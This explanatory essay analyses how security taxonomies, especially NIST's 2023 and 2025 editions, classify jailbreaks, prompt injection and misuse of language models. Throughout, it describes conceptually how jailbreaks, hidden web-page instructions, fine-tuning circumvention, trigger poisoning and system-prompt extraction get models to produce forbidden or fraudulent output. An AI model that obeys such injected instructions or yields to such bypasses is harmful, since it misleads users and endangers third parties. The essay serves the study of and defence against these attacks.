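# Getting a language model to produce forbidden content: is misuse a separate attacker goal beside integrity, availability and privacy?

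## The three classic attacker goals and the attack that does not fit them

Adversarial machine learning is the branch of computer security that studies attacks on systems that learn from data, and defences against those attacks. Since the mid-2000s, researchers in this field have sorted attacks by the damage the attacker wants to do. They usually list three goals: violating a system's integrity, its availability, or the privacy of the information in it. They developed this list with classifiers in mind, which are programs that assign each input to one of a few classes, such as "spam" and "legitimate".

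Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it, and people can ask them for almost anything. Developers therefore train them to refuse some requests, and some users find ways to get the forbidden answers. Someone who obtains weapons instructions this way has clearly defeated a protective measure, but it is hard to say which of integrity, availability and privacy they have violated. Specialists have given at least five answers, and the choice between them affects what counts as a security flaw and who should fix it.

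### Threat models, with a spam filter as the example

Security analysis starts from an asset, which is anything worth protecting, such as a mailbox, a database or the model itself. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) defines a security goal as a requirement whose violation partly or wholly compromises an asset, and a threat model as a profile of the attackers that describes their motivation and capabilities. In practice, a threat model lists the asset and its owner (for a chatbot, usually the company that develops or deploys it), the adversary, the adversary's goal, and the adversary's capabilities, such as whether they can tamper with training data or only send inputs to the finished system. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) adds what the adversary knows about the system.

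People easily confuse an attacker's goal with the technique. Suppose a spam filter periodically retrains on new mail, and an attacker sends it messages written to influence what it learns. The attacker may want the filter to let later spam through, or to discard someone's ordinary mail. Barreno and colleagues put these goals in different classes, although the method is the same.

The three violations are also easiest to define for a spam filter. An integrity violation occurs when spam gets through, for example because the spammer has replaced familiar spam words with rarer synonyms. An availability violation occurs when the filter blocks legitimate mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes such an attack on the SpamBayes filter. The attacker sends messages with an enormous vocabulary, and the filter learns to treat every word in them as a sign of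 spam and starts blocking normal mail. The user is then likely to switch the filter off, which lets the spam through as well. A privacy violation occurs when the attacker uses the filter's decisions to infer something confidential about the mail it was trained on.

Barreno and colleagues write the contest down as a game. The defender chooses a learning procedure, the attacker chooses a way of generating messages, and the cost to each side depends on the sum

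Σ C(x, f(x), y)

over all the messages in the test, where x is a message, f(x) is the filter's verdict on it and y is its true label. So every message has a right answer, and an attack succeeds by producing wrong ones. For ease of exposition the paper also assumes that whatever costs the defender benefits the attacker to a similar degree, though it adds that its arguments extend to other cost functions.

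### How privacy joined the list

Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam message could get it past a simple statistical filter while leaving it readable. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) introduced the first version of the scheme. It sorted attacks along three axes: whether the attacker influences training or only probes the finished system, how specific the target is, and whether the attack violates integrity or availability.

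Their running example was an intrusion detection system, a program that watches a network for signs of a break-in. They distinguished an "attack", which targets the learning system, from an "intrusion", which targets the computers behind it. The learner was there to protect assets held elsewhere. The 2006 paper recognised that attackers probe a learner for information about its internal state, but it counted this as a method, and its violation axis had no category for the loss of a secret. The 2010 version still had only the two values, though it narrowed availability slightly. An availability violation, previously defined as so many errors of either kind that the system becomes unusable, was now a denial of service, usually caused by blocking benign input.

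Privacy arrived with Huang and colleagues in 2011, three of whom had also worked on the earlier papers. They noted that the original taxonomy had not captured privacy violations, said that these differ in quality from the other two, and called the addition "an important extension". The new entry came with a measure of its own, differential privacy, which they took from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. Let M be a procedure that answers questions about a database with some randomness in its answers. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in a single row, and for any answer t,

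log( Pr[M(D₁) = t] / Pr[M(D₂) = t] ) ≤ ε.

When ε is small, an observer can learn almost nothing about any one person's row from the answer. The paper also described a defence that meets the definition by adding a calibrated amount of random noise to what the system releases.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, started from confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three classic properties in general computer security. They added "a fourth property, privacy", but in the next paragraph returned to three risks because confidentiality and privacy are so close. (Roughly, confidentiality in their usage protects the model and its training data as property, and privacy protects the people the data describe.) They also defined integrity much more broadly than Barreno and colleagues had. Their definition covers attacks that induce "particular outputs or behaviors of the adversary's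 choosing" and doesn't mention false negatives. They put the effect of AI on safety in society outside their scope.

By 2017 the wording of the three goals had more or less settled. For Biggio and Roli, an integrity violation evades detection without compromising normal operation, an availability violation takes away functions legitimate users rely on, and a privacy violation yields private information about the system, its users or its data. Researchers applied these three categories to language models. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) illustrates them with queries that exhaust a system's resources, poisoned training data that leads to wrong predictions, and attacks that extract a model through its answers.

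The list has therefore grown once already, five years after its first version, and some of the people who wrote that version helped extend it. That makes it hard to reject a fourth goal merely because the list has three. But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because adding privacy brought machine learning security into line with the rest of computer security, where confidentiality was a standard property long before 2011. Misuse, the use of a model for ends its owner forbids, has no equivalent among the classical three.

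### How a chatbot learns to refuse, and what a jailbreak is

After its initial training on text, a language model has no particular tendency to refuse requests. It learns to refuse in a further round of training, in which the developer scores its responses and adjusts it towards those that score well. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write that the models in ChatGPT traditionally learned a "refusal boundary", under which they should either comply fully or decline outright, depending on the user's intent. This works quite well for obviously harmful requests but badly for questions that a student and a bomb-maker might both ask.

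OpenAI changed what its safety training rewards with GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, OpenAI's own summary of that work, training now penalises responses that violate the company's safety policies, more heavily for worse violations, and rewards the remaining responses for being helpful. A partial answer, or a refusal that points to safer alternatives, can score well.

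Both methods leave the model with a learned tendency, held in the same network that writes the answers. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer's instructions, the user's message and any outside text reach the model as one sequence, and that nothing in current models enforces the difference in authority between them. Developers also add filters that screen what goes into a model and what comes out, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* judges that such technical safeguards reduce specific vulnerabilities but "have significant limitations".

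Two kinds of rules govern what a model may produce. A usage policy sets out what people may do with a product, and a behaviour policy describes what the model should do. OpenAI's behaviour policy is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*, a third-party page that reproduces OpenAI's description, presents the usage policies as a complement to the Model Spec. Policy-violating content is output that the developer's or deployer's rules forbid, whether or not it is illegal or harmful.

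A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce output its restrictions were meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks depend on the wording of a single message, some build up over a conversation, and some come from automated search. Zhou and colleagues cite two reasons that Wei and colleagues give for why jailbreaks succeed. First, the model has learned both to be helpful and to refuse, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. Second, safety training covers less than the training that gave the model its abilities, so the model understands some requests that it never learned to refuse.

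Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that researchers at the network company Cisco got past the safety filters of major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88 per cent.

### Four test cases

The rival classifications are easier to compare on fixed examples, and four will do.

In the **spam case**, a spammer rewords a message so that a filter lets it through. In the **weapons case**, a user jailbreaks a chatbot and gets instructions for making a weapon. In the **abusive-text case**, a user jailbreaks a chatbot and gets abuse aimed at a private person who has no part in the conversation. In the **hidden-instruction case**, someone plants an instruction in a web page, and an AI assistant that reads the page while working for its user recommends a fraudulent site to that user.

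The hidden-instruction case is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions in material the model reads make it act against its user. People sometimes loosely call this a jailbreak, but the threat models differ. According to Zhou and colleagues, jailbreak researchers assume a malicious user and an honest provider, while prompt injection researchers assume a benign user and a malicious outsider.

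The spam case is an integrity violation under every definition given so far. The hidden-instruction case also fits integrity fairly easily, at least in the broad sense used by Papernot and colleagues, because the user asked in good faith and received an output that someone else had chosen. The other two cases are harder to classify.

### The weapons case against the triad

Availability is the easiest to rule out. The service still runs, for this user and for everyone else, and nobody's legitimate request has failed.

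Privacy also seems untouched. The attack has not leaked personal records, another customer's conversation or any part of the model, and the facts in the answer may be available in a good library. The abusive-text case looks more like a privacy violation because it involves a private person, but the model may have invented every word, in which case the target has a grievance even though no secret about them has been revealed.

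That leaves integrity. For a spam filter, an integrity violation is an error, a verdict f(x) that differs from the true label y. In the weapons case, however, the answer may be accurate and exactly what the user wanted. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, tested this covertly and released the results in November 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the plans its investigators obtained from common AI platforms as viable. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) names the platforms as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Although the investigators obtained only plans, the finding is evidence against the assumption that forbidden answers are usually bad ones. If accuracy were the standard, a chatbot that got the instructions wrong would have failed worse than one that got them right, even though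 everyone except the user would prefer the wrong instructions.

The wider definition of integrity needs some account of what the developer wanted the model to do before it can distinguish a jailbreak from ordinary use. A jailbreaker gets an output of their choosing, but so does a user who asks for a sonnet, which the service is meant to provide.

The roles have also changed. A spam filter protects its user from an outsider, but in the weapons case the user is the attacker. The model both guards the forbidden content and contains it, so the distinction that Barreno and colleagues drew in 2006 between attacking the learner and breaking into what it protects barely applies. The worst harm probably falls on people outside their two-player game, who neither own the system nor asked for the output.

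There are five main ways to classify a jailbreak. The first is to make misuse a separate attacker goal, as the US standards institute NIST did in January 2024 and as *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (2025) does when it groups jailbreaks with fraud and malware. The second is to treat a jailbreak as an integrity attack on the behaviour the developer intended, and Zhou and colleagues classify it this way, under "behavioral integrity". The third is to treat it as disclosure, because it extracts knowledge that the model should keep back. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) lists bomb-making instructions beside phone numbers as confidential information a model might reveal. The fourth is to call it unauthorised use, in which a person with legitimate access to a service takes from it something the owner never agreed to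 provide. The fifth is to treat harmful content as a problem for AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, which a list of security violations does not need to include.

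## Misuse as a fourth goal: the NIST taxonomy of 2024 and its revision in 2025

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and intends other standards and practice guides to build on it. Compliance is voluntary. The taxonomy listed three attacker goals in March 2023 and four in January 2024, and NIST rewrote the fourth in March 2025. The revision matters more than the addition because the two versions cover rather different attacks.

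### Before the fourth goal

NIST's first attempt at a taxonomy had no separate heading for attackers' goals. Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, sorted the field into attacks, defences and consequences, and divided the attacks by target, technique and the attacker's knowledge. The surveys they drew on, including work by Barreno, Huang, Biggio and Papernot, had treated consequences as part of the attack, under the adversary's intent. Tabassi and colleagues separated the two because consequences also depend on the defences, and because an attacker may cause something other than what they intended. The distinction makes sense for jailbreaks, since someone can defeat a chatbot's restrictions and still get instructions that don't work.

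The 2019 draft also drew on NIST's general guide to risk assessment, which has organisations look for threats to themselves and threats "directed through organizations against other organizations". The weapons case looks a lot like a threat directed through a chatbot's owner at other people. But the draft covered systems that classify things or predict numbers, which give an attacker little to use against a third party.

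NIST withdrew this draft on 8 March 2023 and replaced it the same day with another draft, Oprea and Vassilev's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023). (NIST has kept that title ever since. A 2011 paper by Huang and colleagues has the same title but is a different work.) The new draft did classify attacks by goal, and it listed three: availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. Its main diagram showed them as three separate circles, and none of them corresponded to abuse or misuse.

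In their introduction, Oprea and Vassilev discussed large language models mostly as a privacy problem, because the training data inevitably include addresses and phone numbers that a model might repeat. A short passage at the end described how an attacker might take over the part of a chatbot that identifies what the user wants. The attacker could change the subject without the user noticing, and the user could then receive misleading or harmful advice. Oprea and Vassilev wrote that the potential harms "go beyond the traditional harms considered by AML" (adversarial machine learning).

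The fourth goal may come from this passage. If so, it started from something close to the hidden-instruction case, in which an outsider turns the chatbot against an innocent user. The passage does not include the weapons case, in which the user is the attacker.

### "Abuse violations" in the 2023 edition

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024) published the final version in January 2024, after almost seven months of public comment. NIST numbers it as the 2023 edition. It divides AI systems into predictive ones, such as spam filters, and generative ones, such as chatbots. For predictive systems, the attacker's goals are still integrity, availability and privacy. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add "a fourth attacker objective of abuse", which they describe as specific to those systems.

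An abuse violation occurs when an attacker "repurposes a GenAI system's intended use to achieve their own objectives". The examples are promoting hate speech or discrimination, generating media that incites violence against particular groups, and producing images, text or malicious code that help with a cyberattack.

The 2023 edition describes two routes to abuse. One is direct prompt injection, in which the user types text meant to alter the model's behaviour. Attackers do this to get past safeguards and create misinformation, propaganda, hurtful or sexual content, malware or phishing messages. The edition calls a direct injection with this purpose a jailbreak. It adds that developers have often listed prohibited scenarios and put safeguards around them.

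The other route is indirect prompt injection, as in the hidden-instruction case. Here the edition lists violations of all four goals and divides abuse into fraud, malware and manipulation. Its examples include an assistant that recommends a fraudulent website as trustworthy, an email program that forwards a malicious instruction to other people's assistants, and an experiment in which researchers got Microsoft's Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize.

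These two routes have little in common beyond somebody putting the system to a use its owner did not intend. A jailbreaker wants the output and gets round the developer's safeguards to obtain it. When the attack uses a hidden instruction, the victim is often the user, who never asked for a fraudulent website.

The edition's wording is also a little loose. The part on indirect injection describes abuse as repurposing a system "by way of indirect prompt injection", which, taken literally, would exclude jailbreaks. The glossary has no entry for abuse, although its entry for "adversarial success" mentions an "abuse trigger" alongside the three older goals. The introduction lists the main types of attack as evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse, which mixes techniques (the first two) with attackers' goals (the last two).

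### Wrong summaries, listed twice

A more serious problem is that some attacks appear under two goals with no explanation of the difference.

The 2023 edition has an entry called "manipulation" in its section on integrity and another, a page later, in its section on abuse. Both entries give the same two examples, a hidden instruction that makes a model summarise documents, emails or search queries wrongly and one that makes a search chatbot spread disinformation. Both contain the phrase "adversarially chosen or arbitrarily wrong summaries", and for the summaries both cite the same experiments by Greshake and colleagues.

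The edition can reasonably list an attack twice because it defines adversarial success as achieving one or more of the attacker's objectives. For example, an injected instruction might make an assistant forward a user's private emails and then lie about it. The forwarding would compromise privacy, and the lie would compromise integrity.

Wrong summaries are different because they involve only one kind of damage. Defining integrity violations by the false output and abuse violations by the attacker's purpose would hardly separate the two, since nearly everyone who plants an instruction to falsify a summary has some purpose in doing so. Almost every deliberate integrity violation would then also be an abuse violation.

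The definition also covers attacks on availability and privacy. An attacker who slows an assistant down by giving it a long background task has repurposed it, and so has one who uses a chatbot to look up strangers' phone numbers in its training data. Both are pursuing their own objectives, as attackers do, so the definition, read literally, covers practically every attack on a generative system. It also applies to some ordinary users, such as a student who gets a shop's customer service bot to help with homework.

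General-purpose chatbots pose almost the reverse difficulty. They are intended to answer questions about nearly anything, which could include explosives. We can say that the weapons case repurposes the system only if we know which questions the developer meant to exclude, and the definition doesn't cover exclusions.

Readers of the 2023 edition probably relied on its examples, which make it fairly clear what NIST had in mind. But the examples are all of bad content. If the category depends on them, somebody has to decide what counts as hate speech or propaganda, which is an awkward job for a technical standards institute.

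### "Misuse enablement" in the 2025 edition

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) replaced the definition. They define misuse enablement as deliberately getting round "technical restrictions imposed by the GenAI system's owner on its use", such as restrictions on outputs that could harm others. They use "technical restrictions" to mean defences applied to the system, such as safety training or a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer or deployer puts before the user's messages).

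The 2025 revision also removes indirect prompt injection largely from the misuse category. It says that such attacks can violate "at least three categories of attacker goals" and names availability, integrity and privacy. Misuse is no longer listed, although "at least" does not rule it out. Recommendations of fraudulent products, links to malware and instructions that spread from one assistant to another have moved to the section on integrity, which now also covers wrong summaries and misleading information.

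The two versions compare as follows.

| | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the goal | Abuse violations | Misuse enablement |
| What the attacker does | Repurposes the system's intended use for their own objectives | Deliberately circumvents the owner's technical restrictions on use |
| What the definition depends on | The owner's intended use and the attacker's purpose | The existence of a restriction and an attempt to get round it |
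| Examples given with the definition | Hate speech, discrimination, incitement to violence, cyberattacks | Restrictions on outputs that could harm others |
| Indirect prompt injection | Can violate all four goals | Can violate "at least three", with misuse not among those named |
| Fraud and links to malware through hidden instructions | Abuse | Integrity |
| Wrong summaries and disinformation through hidden instructions | Integrity and abuse | Integrity |

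The revision had two new authors, Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, and Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute. Both institutes are government bodies that work on the risks of advanced AI. The summary at the front of the document changed in a similar direction to the new wording, from "security and privacy challenges" in the 2023 edition to attacks on systems' "security, privacy, and safety" in the 2025 edition. The new authors' involvement might explain both changes, but the author list is weak evidence for this because all six authors declare equal contributions.

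The 2025 edition explains the scope of misuse enablement, but its definition of the category doesn't mention the earlier term, "abuse". One plausible reason for the new name is consistency with other work at NIST. The introduction and later sections cite NIST's draft guidance for developers on managing the misuse of foundation models (large models that others adapt for many purposes), which used the term "misuse". The change was incomplete, since "abuse" is among the keywords of the 2025 edition. It wasn't among those of the 2023 edition, even though that edition had a category by that name.

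This was still NIST's position on 13 November 2026, when its page for the publication listed the March 2025 edition and no successor. NIST uploaded a corrected file with updated author affiliations in April 2025. In June 2025 it reported an error in the index of attacks, on the page before the entry for misuse.

### The four test cases under each definition

| | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
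| Spam case | Integrity | Integrity |
| Weapons case | Abuse | Misuse enablement |
| Abusive-text case | Abuse | Misuse enablement |
| Hidden-instruction case | Abuse, and arguably integrity | Integrity |

Evading a spam filter is still an integrity violation, because a spam filter is a predictive system and both editions give predictive systems only the three classic goals. But many chatbots also have filters, and a user who disguises a request to get it past one does roughly what the spammer does. That act is an integrity violation if the system under discussion is the filter, and misuse enablement if it is the whole chatbot.

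The weapons case fits the 2025 edition very well. The user in that case carries out what the edition's glossary defines as a jailbreak, a direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions on outputs. The case also fits the 2023 edition, though mainly through its discussion of bypassing safeguards. That edition's examples of abuse do not include weapons instructions.

The 2023 edition seems to have been written with abusive text most clearly in mind, since its examples include hate speech and hurtful content. Abusive text remains in the category in 2025, but now because the user got round a restriction to produce it. The unpleasantness of the text has no direct bearing on whether it counts.

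The 2023 edition gives almost exactly the hidden-instruction case as an example of abuse, though the case would also fit its description of integrity violations as threats that make a system untrustworthy. The 2025 edition puts this case under integrity alone.

Only one of the four cases clearly changes category, but the revision was larger than that suggests. Suppose instead that the person who wants abusive text uses a model whose developer never trained it to refuse such requests. The target receives the same messages and suffers the same harm. Under the 2023 definition, this is still plausibly an abuse violation, since the user has used a writing tool to promote hatred. Under the 2025 definition, it is not an attack, because there was no restriction to circumvent.

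Or suppose the chatbot does have safety training, but the training never covered weapons instructions, so a user who asks for them in plain words gets them. A written usage policy may well forbid the request, but the user does not seem to have deliberately circumvented any technical restriction. Misuse enablement is therefore narrower than misuse in the ordinary sense, which is using a model for purposes its owner forbids, and a developer who counted only misuse enablement would miss some ordinary misuse.

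### The case for a separate goal

NIST mainly argues that restrictions on use have given attackers a new target. A model without safety training has no safeguard to defeat, so someone who wants dangerous information from it can just ask. Safety training adds a barrier but leaves much of the underlying ability in place, and NIST notes in the 2025 edition that attackers can target the training "to recover or re-enable potentially harmful capabilities".

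A restriction of this kind has the usual features of an asset in a threat model, since it has an owner and a purpose and can fail under deliberate attack. Spam filters had no close equivalent. A spam filter is itself a protective measure, but its owner has no reason to protect other people from what its users might do with it. That would explain why researchers went so long without a fourth goal, and it makes the addition look less like an ad hoc fix for an inconvenient example.

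The argument also applies to attacks made outside conversation. Someone who can modify a model may train it further until it stops refusing, which the 2025 edition calls fine-tuning circumvention. Someone who can tamper with its training data may plant a phrase that later makes the model give forbidden answers to anyone who types it. Both attacks can succeed before the model produces any forbidden text. The name probably includes "enablement" because the attacker removes the barrier, while the harmful use may come later or from somebody else.

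Developers restrict different things, but the techniques for getting round the restrictions are often the same across models and kinds of misuse. A trick that makes a chatbot drop its rules may well work for both weapons instructions and abuse. The 2025 edition therefore concludes that one can classify these attacks "without specificity as to the particular kinds of misuse" that developers want to prevent.

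This is an improvement because two companies with opposite policies on sexual content can use the same category, and NIST doesn't have to say which is right. Researchers can also study how restrictions fail without first deciding what is harmful.

The 2025 edition also says, however, that many of the same techniques serve other goals, such as extracting private information from a model. Shared techniques are a good reason to group the many kinds of misuse into one category, but not to separate that category from integrity or privacy. The case for a fourth goal therefore has to rest on the claim that restrictions are a new kind of target.

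Another advantage of the revised scheme is that it mostly separates attacks on the user from attacks by the user. The 2025 edition notes that a third party carries out an indirect injection, which often harms the user. It also connects integrity violations with people's trust in a system's output. In the weapons case, the person gets what they asked for, and their trust is not at issue. One rough test is therefore whether the person who received the output wanted it. The test isn't perfect, because the edition also recognises integrity violations by users, such as talking an AI agent into running harmful commands on the company's database. But it sorts the four test cases correctly, and the old definition of abuse offered no comparable test.

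### What the narrower definition leaves unsettled

The new wording addresses the complaint that practically every attack repurposes a system, because an attacker who slows a chatbot down or reconstructs part of its internal design hasn't necessarily bypassed a restriction on its use. But the new wording keeps some of the old breadth, mainly because of what counts as a technical restriction.

System prompts count as technical restrictions, and they can contain any instruction. The 2025 edition gives the example of a prompt that makes a chatbot a concise financial assistant. If the prompt also tells the assistant to stick to finance, a user who gets it to write a sonnet has circumvented a technical restriction on its use. Under the literal definition, this is misuse enablement, the same category as the weapons case. Perhaps that is acceptable, since a standard can group trivial and grave attacks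 together and leave severity to a separate assessment, but the category's name sounds more serious than some of the attacks it covers.

System prompts also blur the line the revision drew around hidden instructions. An instruction planted in a web page may work by overriding the system prompt, in which case an outsider has circumvented one of the owner's technical restrictions. The 2025 edition lists "jailbreaking" as a technique for integrity attacks through indirect injection, although its glossary defines a jailbreak as something the primary user does. Misuse also overlaps with privacy. Deployers often instruct a chatbot not to reveal its system prompt. A user who extracts the prompt anyway has both broken a restriction and obtained confidential information, which the edition classifies as a privacy compromise.

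Misuse is also probably not specific to generative AI. A face recognition service might block searches for certain people, and a customer might find a way round the block, though the service generates nothing. The 2025 edition is inconsistent on this point. It describes the category as "GenAI-specific" in one sentence and as "especially relevant" to generative AI a little later, and its glossary refers to restrictions imposed by the owner of an "AI system". The broader wording seems right, because the argument depends on an owner restricting the use of a capable system.

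NIST describes attackers' goals by the system properties they seek to violate and leaves aside their ultimate motives. Circumventing a restriction can therefore be a goal, even though the person in the weapons case does it only to get a weapon. If goals had to be ultimate motives, the older ones would fail too, since a spammer violates a filter's integrity only to sell pills.

But this reply shows that the fourth goal is odd. Availability, integrity and privacy are properties that a system can have or lose. The 2025 edition presents its classification of attacks on generative AI as based on such properties, but it adds misuse enablement as an "additional category" of attack without naming any property that it violates. The best candidate is something like the system's ability to keep to its owner's restrictions under pressure. Spam filters needed no separate word for this, because a filter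 that gave way under pressure was making errors, which integrity already covered. Whether a chatbot that gives way also fails in integrity depends on whether keeping to the restrictions is part of what its owner built it to do.

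## Jailbreaks as integrity attacks on the developer's intended behaviour

NIST's definition of integrity may already cover jailbreaks. According to the 2025 edition, an attacker violates a generative system's integrity by forcing it "to misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that suits the attacker. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, so refusal is presumably one of these objectives. In the weapons case, the user makes the chatbot fail at this objective and gets the output they wanted, which meets both parts of the definition. Anyone who proposes a fourth goal therefore has to explain what it adds.

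*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) supports this reading by describing jailbreaks as attempts to get outputs that a model is "explicitly designed to refuse". The glossary of the 2025 edition also allows for failures other than wrong labels. It defines an adversarial example, the usual tool of an integrity attack on a classifier, as a modified input that causes "misclassification or misbehavior".

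The argument depends on NIST's broad wording. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* describes integrity attacks more narrowly, as attacks on the accuracy and reliability of outputs that lead to incorrect predictions, and working weapons instructions are not an incorrect prediction. But NIST doesn't seem to have broadened its definition to cover chatbots, because the 2025 edition uses nearly the same words for predictive systems such as spam filters.

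### From the true label to the permitted outputs

Suppose a spam filter f correctly gives a message x its true label y, "spam". In an evasion attack, the spammer finds a reworded message x′ for which

f(x′) ≠ y.

The new message still advertises the same pills, so its true label is still y and the filter has made an error.

For a jailbreak, let M be the language model, and let S(x) be the set of outputs that the developer's specification allows in response to an input x. The attacker looks for an input x′ for which

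M(x′) ∉ S(x′).

Evasion is the special case in which S(x′) contains only the true label. The formula for jailbreaks therefore also covers evading spam filters, which is the formal reason to think one category is enough.

NIST's definition also requires the output to serve the attacker. If A is the set of outputs the attacker wants, an integrity violation requires M(x′) to be in A and outside S(x′). This separates jailbreaks from ordinary use. The broad definition by Papernot and colleagues could not do so without some account of the developer's intentions. If a user asks for a sonnet and gets one, the output is what the user wanted, but it is also in S(x′) because the developer allows it. If a chatbot invents a court case for a law student, the output is probably outside S(x′), but nobody wanted it, so this is an ordinary error.

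Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can succeed once and fail the next time. An attack might then count as successful if

Pr[M(x′) ∉ S(x′)] > ε

for some chosen threshold ε. (This ε has nothing to do with the one in differential privacy.)

One consequence of replacing y with S is that an output's truth no longer determines whether it is acceptable. S can exclude accurate instructions and include a refusal that contains no information. It can also exclude instructions that don't work, so we no longer have to say that a chatbot fails worse when it gets the recipe wrong. The formula counts both the working recipe and the faulty one as violations, but it doesn't capture that the working one is more serious.

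This also makes S depend on what the chatbot's owner has decided to allow, so the same answer can be a successful attack on one chatbot and normal service from another. Whether a message is spam, by contrast, depends mostly on the message and its recipient, though people may disagree about the odd newsletter. The argument also assumes that the developer's rules are precise enough to define S, which they may not be.

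Jailbreaks also differ in how x′ relates to x. An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier typically makes changes too small for people to notice, so the true label stays the same. A jailbreaker has no such constraint, and x′ may in effect be a different request. Suppose a developer lets a chatbot discuss dangerous drug doses with anyone who says they are a nurse, and a user lies about being one. The answer is in S(x′) because the rules allow it for that input. The model has done what the developer intended, even though the user deceived the developer. We could make S depend on who the user really is, but then a model could violate its specification because of a fact it could not check.

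The integrity reading has one advantage over misuse enablement, which leaves out forbidden answers that a user gets just by asking plainly. These answers are still outside S, so the failure counts as one of integrity if we accept that a plain question can "force" a system to do something. If the owner allows everything, neither category applies.

### Jailbreaks as adversarial examples

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) helped establish this view by connecting the jailbreaks that people were then finding by hand with a decade of work on adversarial examples. Earlier work had concentrated on misclassification, and the paper broadened the term "adversarial example" to cover inputs that cause harmful behaviour. In its formal definition, the attacker looks for an input X for which isToxic(Gen(X)) is true, where Gen is a model "that is never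 supposed to generate" toxic text. This is the same as M(x′) ∉ S(x′), with S defined as all text that isn't toxic.

In the experiments, isToxic only checked whether the output contained a word from a list, a definition Carlini and colleagues called extremely simplistic. This made success easy to measure automatically, but it made S the same for every input. A real policy might depend on the input, for example by allowing a historian to quote a slur.

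Carlini and colleagues first tried existing attacks on text, letting the attacker change up to 30 tokens (words or parts of words). The better attack made GPT-2, which had no safety training, produce the toxic text in 84 per cent of cases when the attacker's tokens came after the question. Against Vicuna, whose developers had trained it to avoid such text, the figure was 8 per cent. This low figure was weak evidence that Vicuna was safe, because the attacks also failed in a test built so that a successful input was known to exist. When Carlini and colleagues attacked models that also accepted images, small changes to an image were enough to produce harmful text.

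These models date from 2023, and attacks on text have improved greatly since. The 2025 edition describes automated searches for jailbreaks, some of which adapt methods that researchers developed against text classifiers. This overlap makes it natural to read jailbreaks as integrity attacks, but it doesn't prove that they are, because attackers with different goals can use the same method.

Another 2023 paper, *Jailbroken* by Wei and colleagues, gave the two explanations for why jailbreaks work that the first section described. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps both and adds a lack of robustness and a class of mixed attacks. One of the original explanations is that the model can interpret some inputs its safety training never covered. This is close to the spam case, in which a spammer uses rare synonyms that the filter hasn't learned.

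The other explanation, that attackers set helpfulness against refusal, is a little hard to fit to the definition. The developer intended both helpfulness and refusal, so a jailbroken model fails at one intended objective while doing fairly well at the other. We can call the result misperformance only if the developer meant refusal to take priority for that request. S can include this ranking, but the phrase "intended objectives" doesn't specify it.

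Some more recent work has no separate category for misuse. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks and defences and labels threats by availability, confidentiality or integrity, though it also puts the consequences of misuse outside its scope. Zhou and colleagues explicitly put jailbreaks under integrity. They list a model's behaviour among the assets that security should protect, and define that behaviour as the policies the model should follow, including its policies on refusal. They coded 44.2 per cent of 120 studies as concerning "behavioral integrity". This category also covers attacks on the order of authority between developer and user, so the figure doesn't count jailbreak studies alone. It mainly shows that researchers can apply the category widely.

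Official guidance also uses the older vocabulary. Paganini (2025) reports in *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* that the German Federal Office for Information Security uses "evasion attacks" for inputs that get past a language model's safeguards.

Not everyone classes jailbreaks as integrity attacks. The thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts adversarial examples under integrity but jailbreaking under "governance and control". That category also includes model theft and supply-chain weaknesses, so it is too broad to show much about what a jailbreaker violates. The scheme also separates two things that can be identical, since an automated search for adversarial examples may well produce a jailbreak.

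### Two meanings of integrity

In much of computer security, integrity means that nobody has altered data or a program without permission. A jailbreak that uses only typed prompts normally alters neither. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay the same, so other customers get the same chatbot as before.

The other meaning of integrity is correct behaviour, and it is at least as old. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for a US Air Force project, starts by observing that military security policy had concentrated on who could see classified information. Biba also wanted to protect the information's validity. He wrote that part of a computer system has integrity if people can trust it "to adhere to a well-defined code of behavior", and that the aim is for it to perform as its creator intended.

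Biba also made clear that the code need not be good. He compared a system with integrity to a person of integrity, whom we expect to follow some standard consistently, whatever we think of the standard. This fits the integrity reading of jailbreaks well, because a jailbreak can then violate a chatbot's integrity whatever its developer's policy is.

But Biba set out to prevent improper modification, which he called sabotage. He could protect a program's behaviour by preventing improper modification because he assumed that somebody had already verified that the program behaved properly. A correct program should stay correct if nobody tampers with it.

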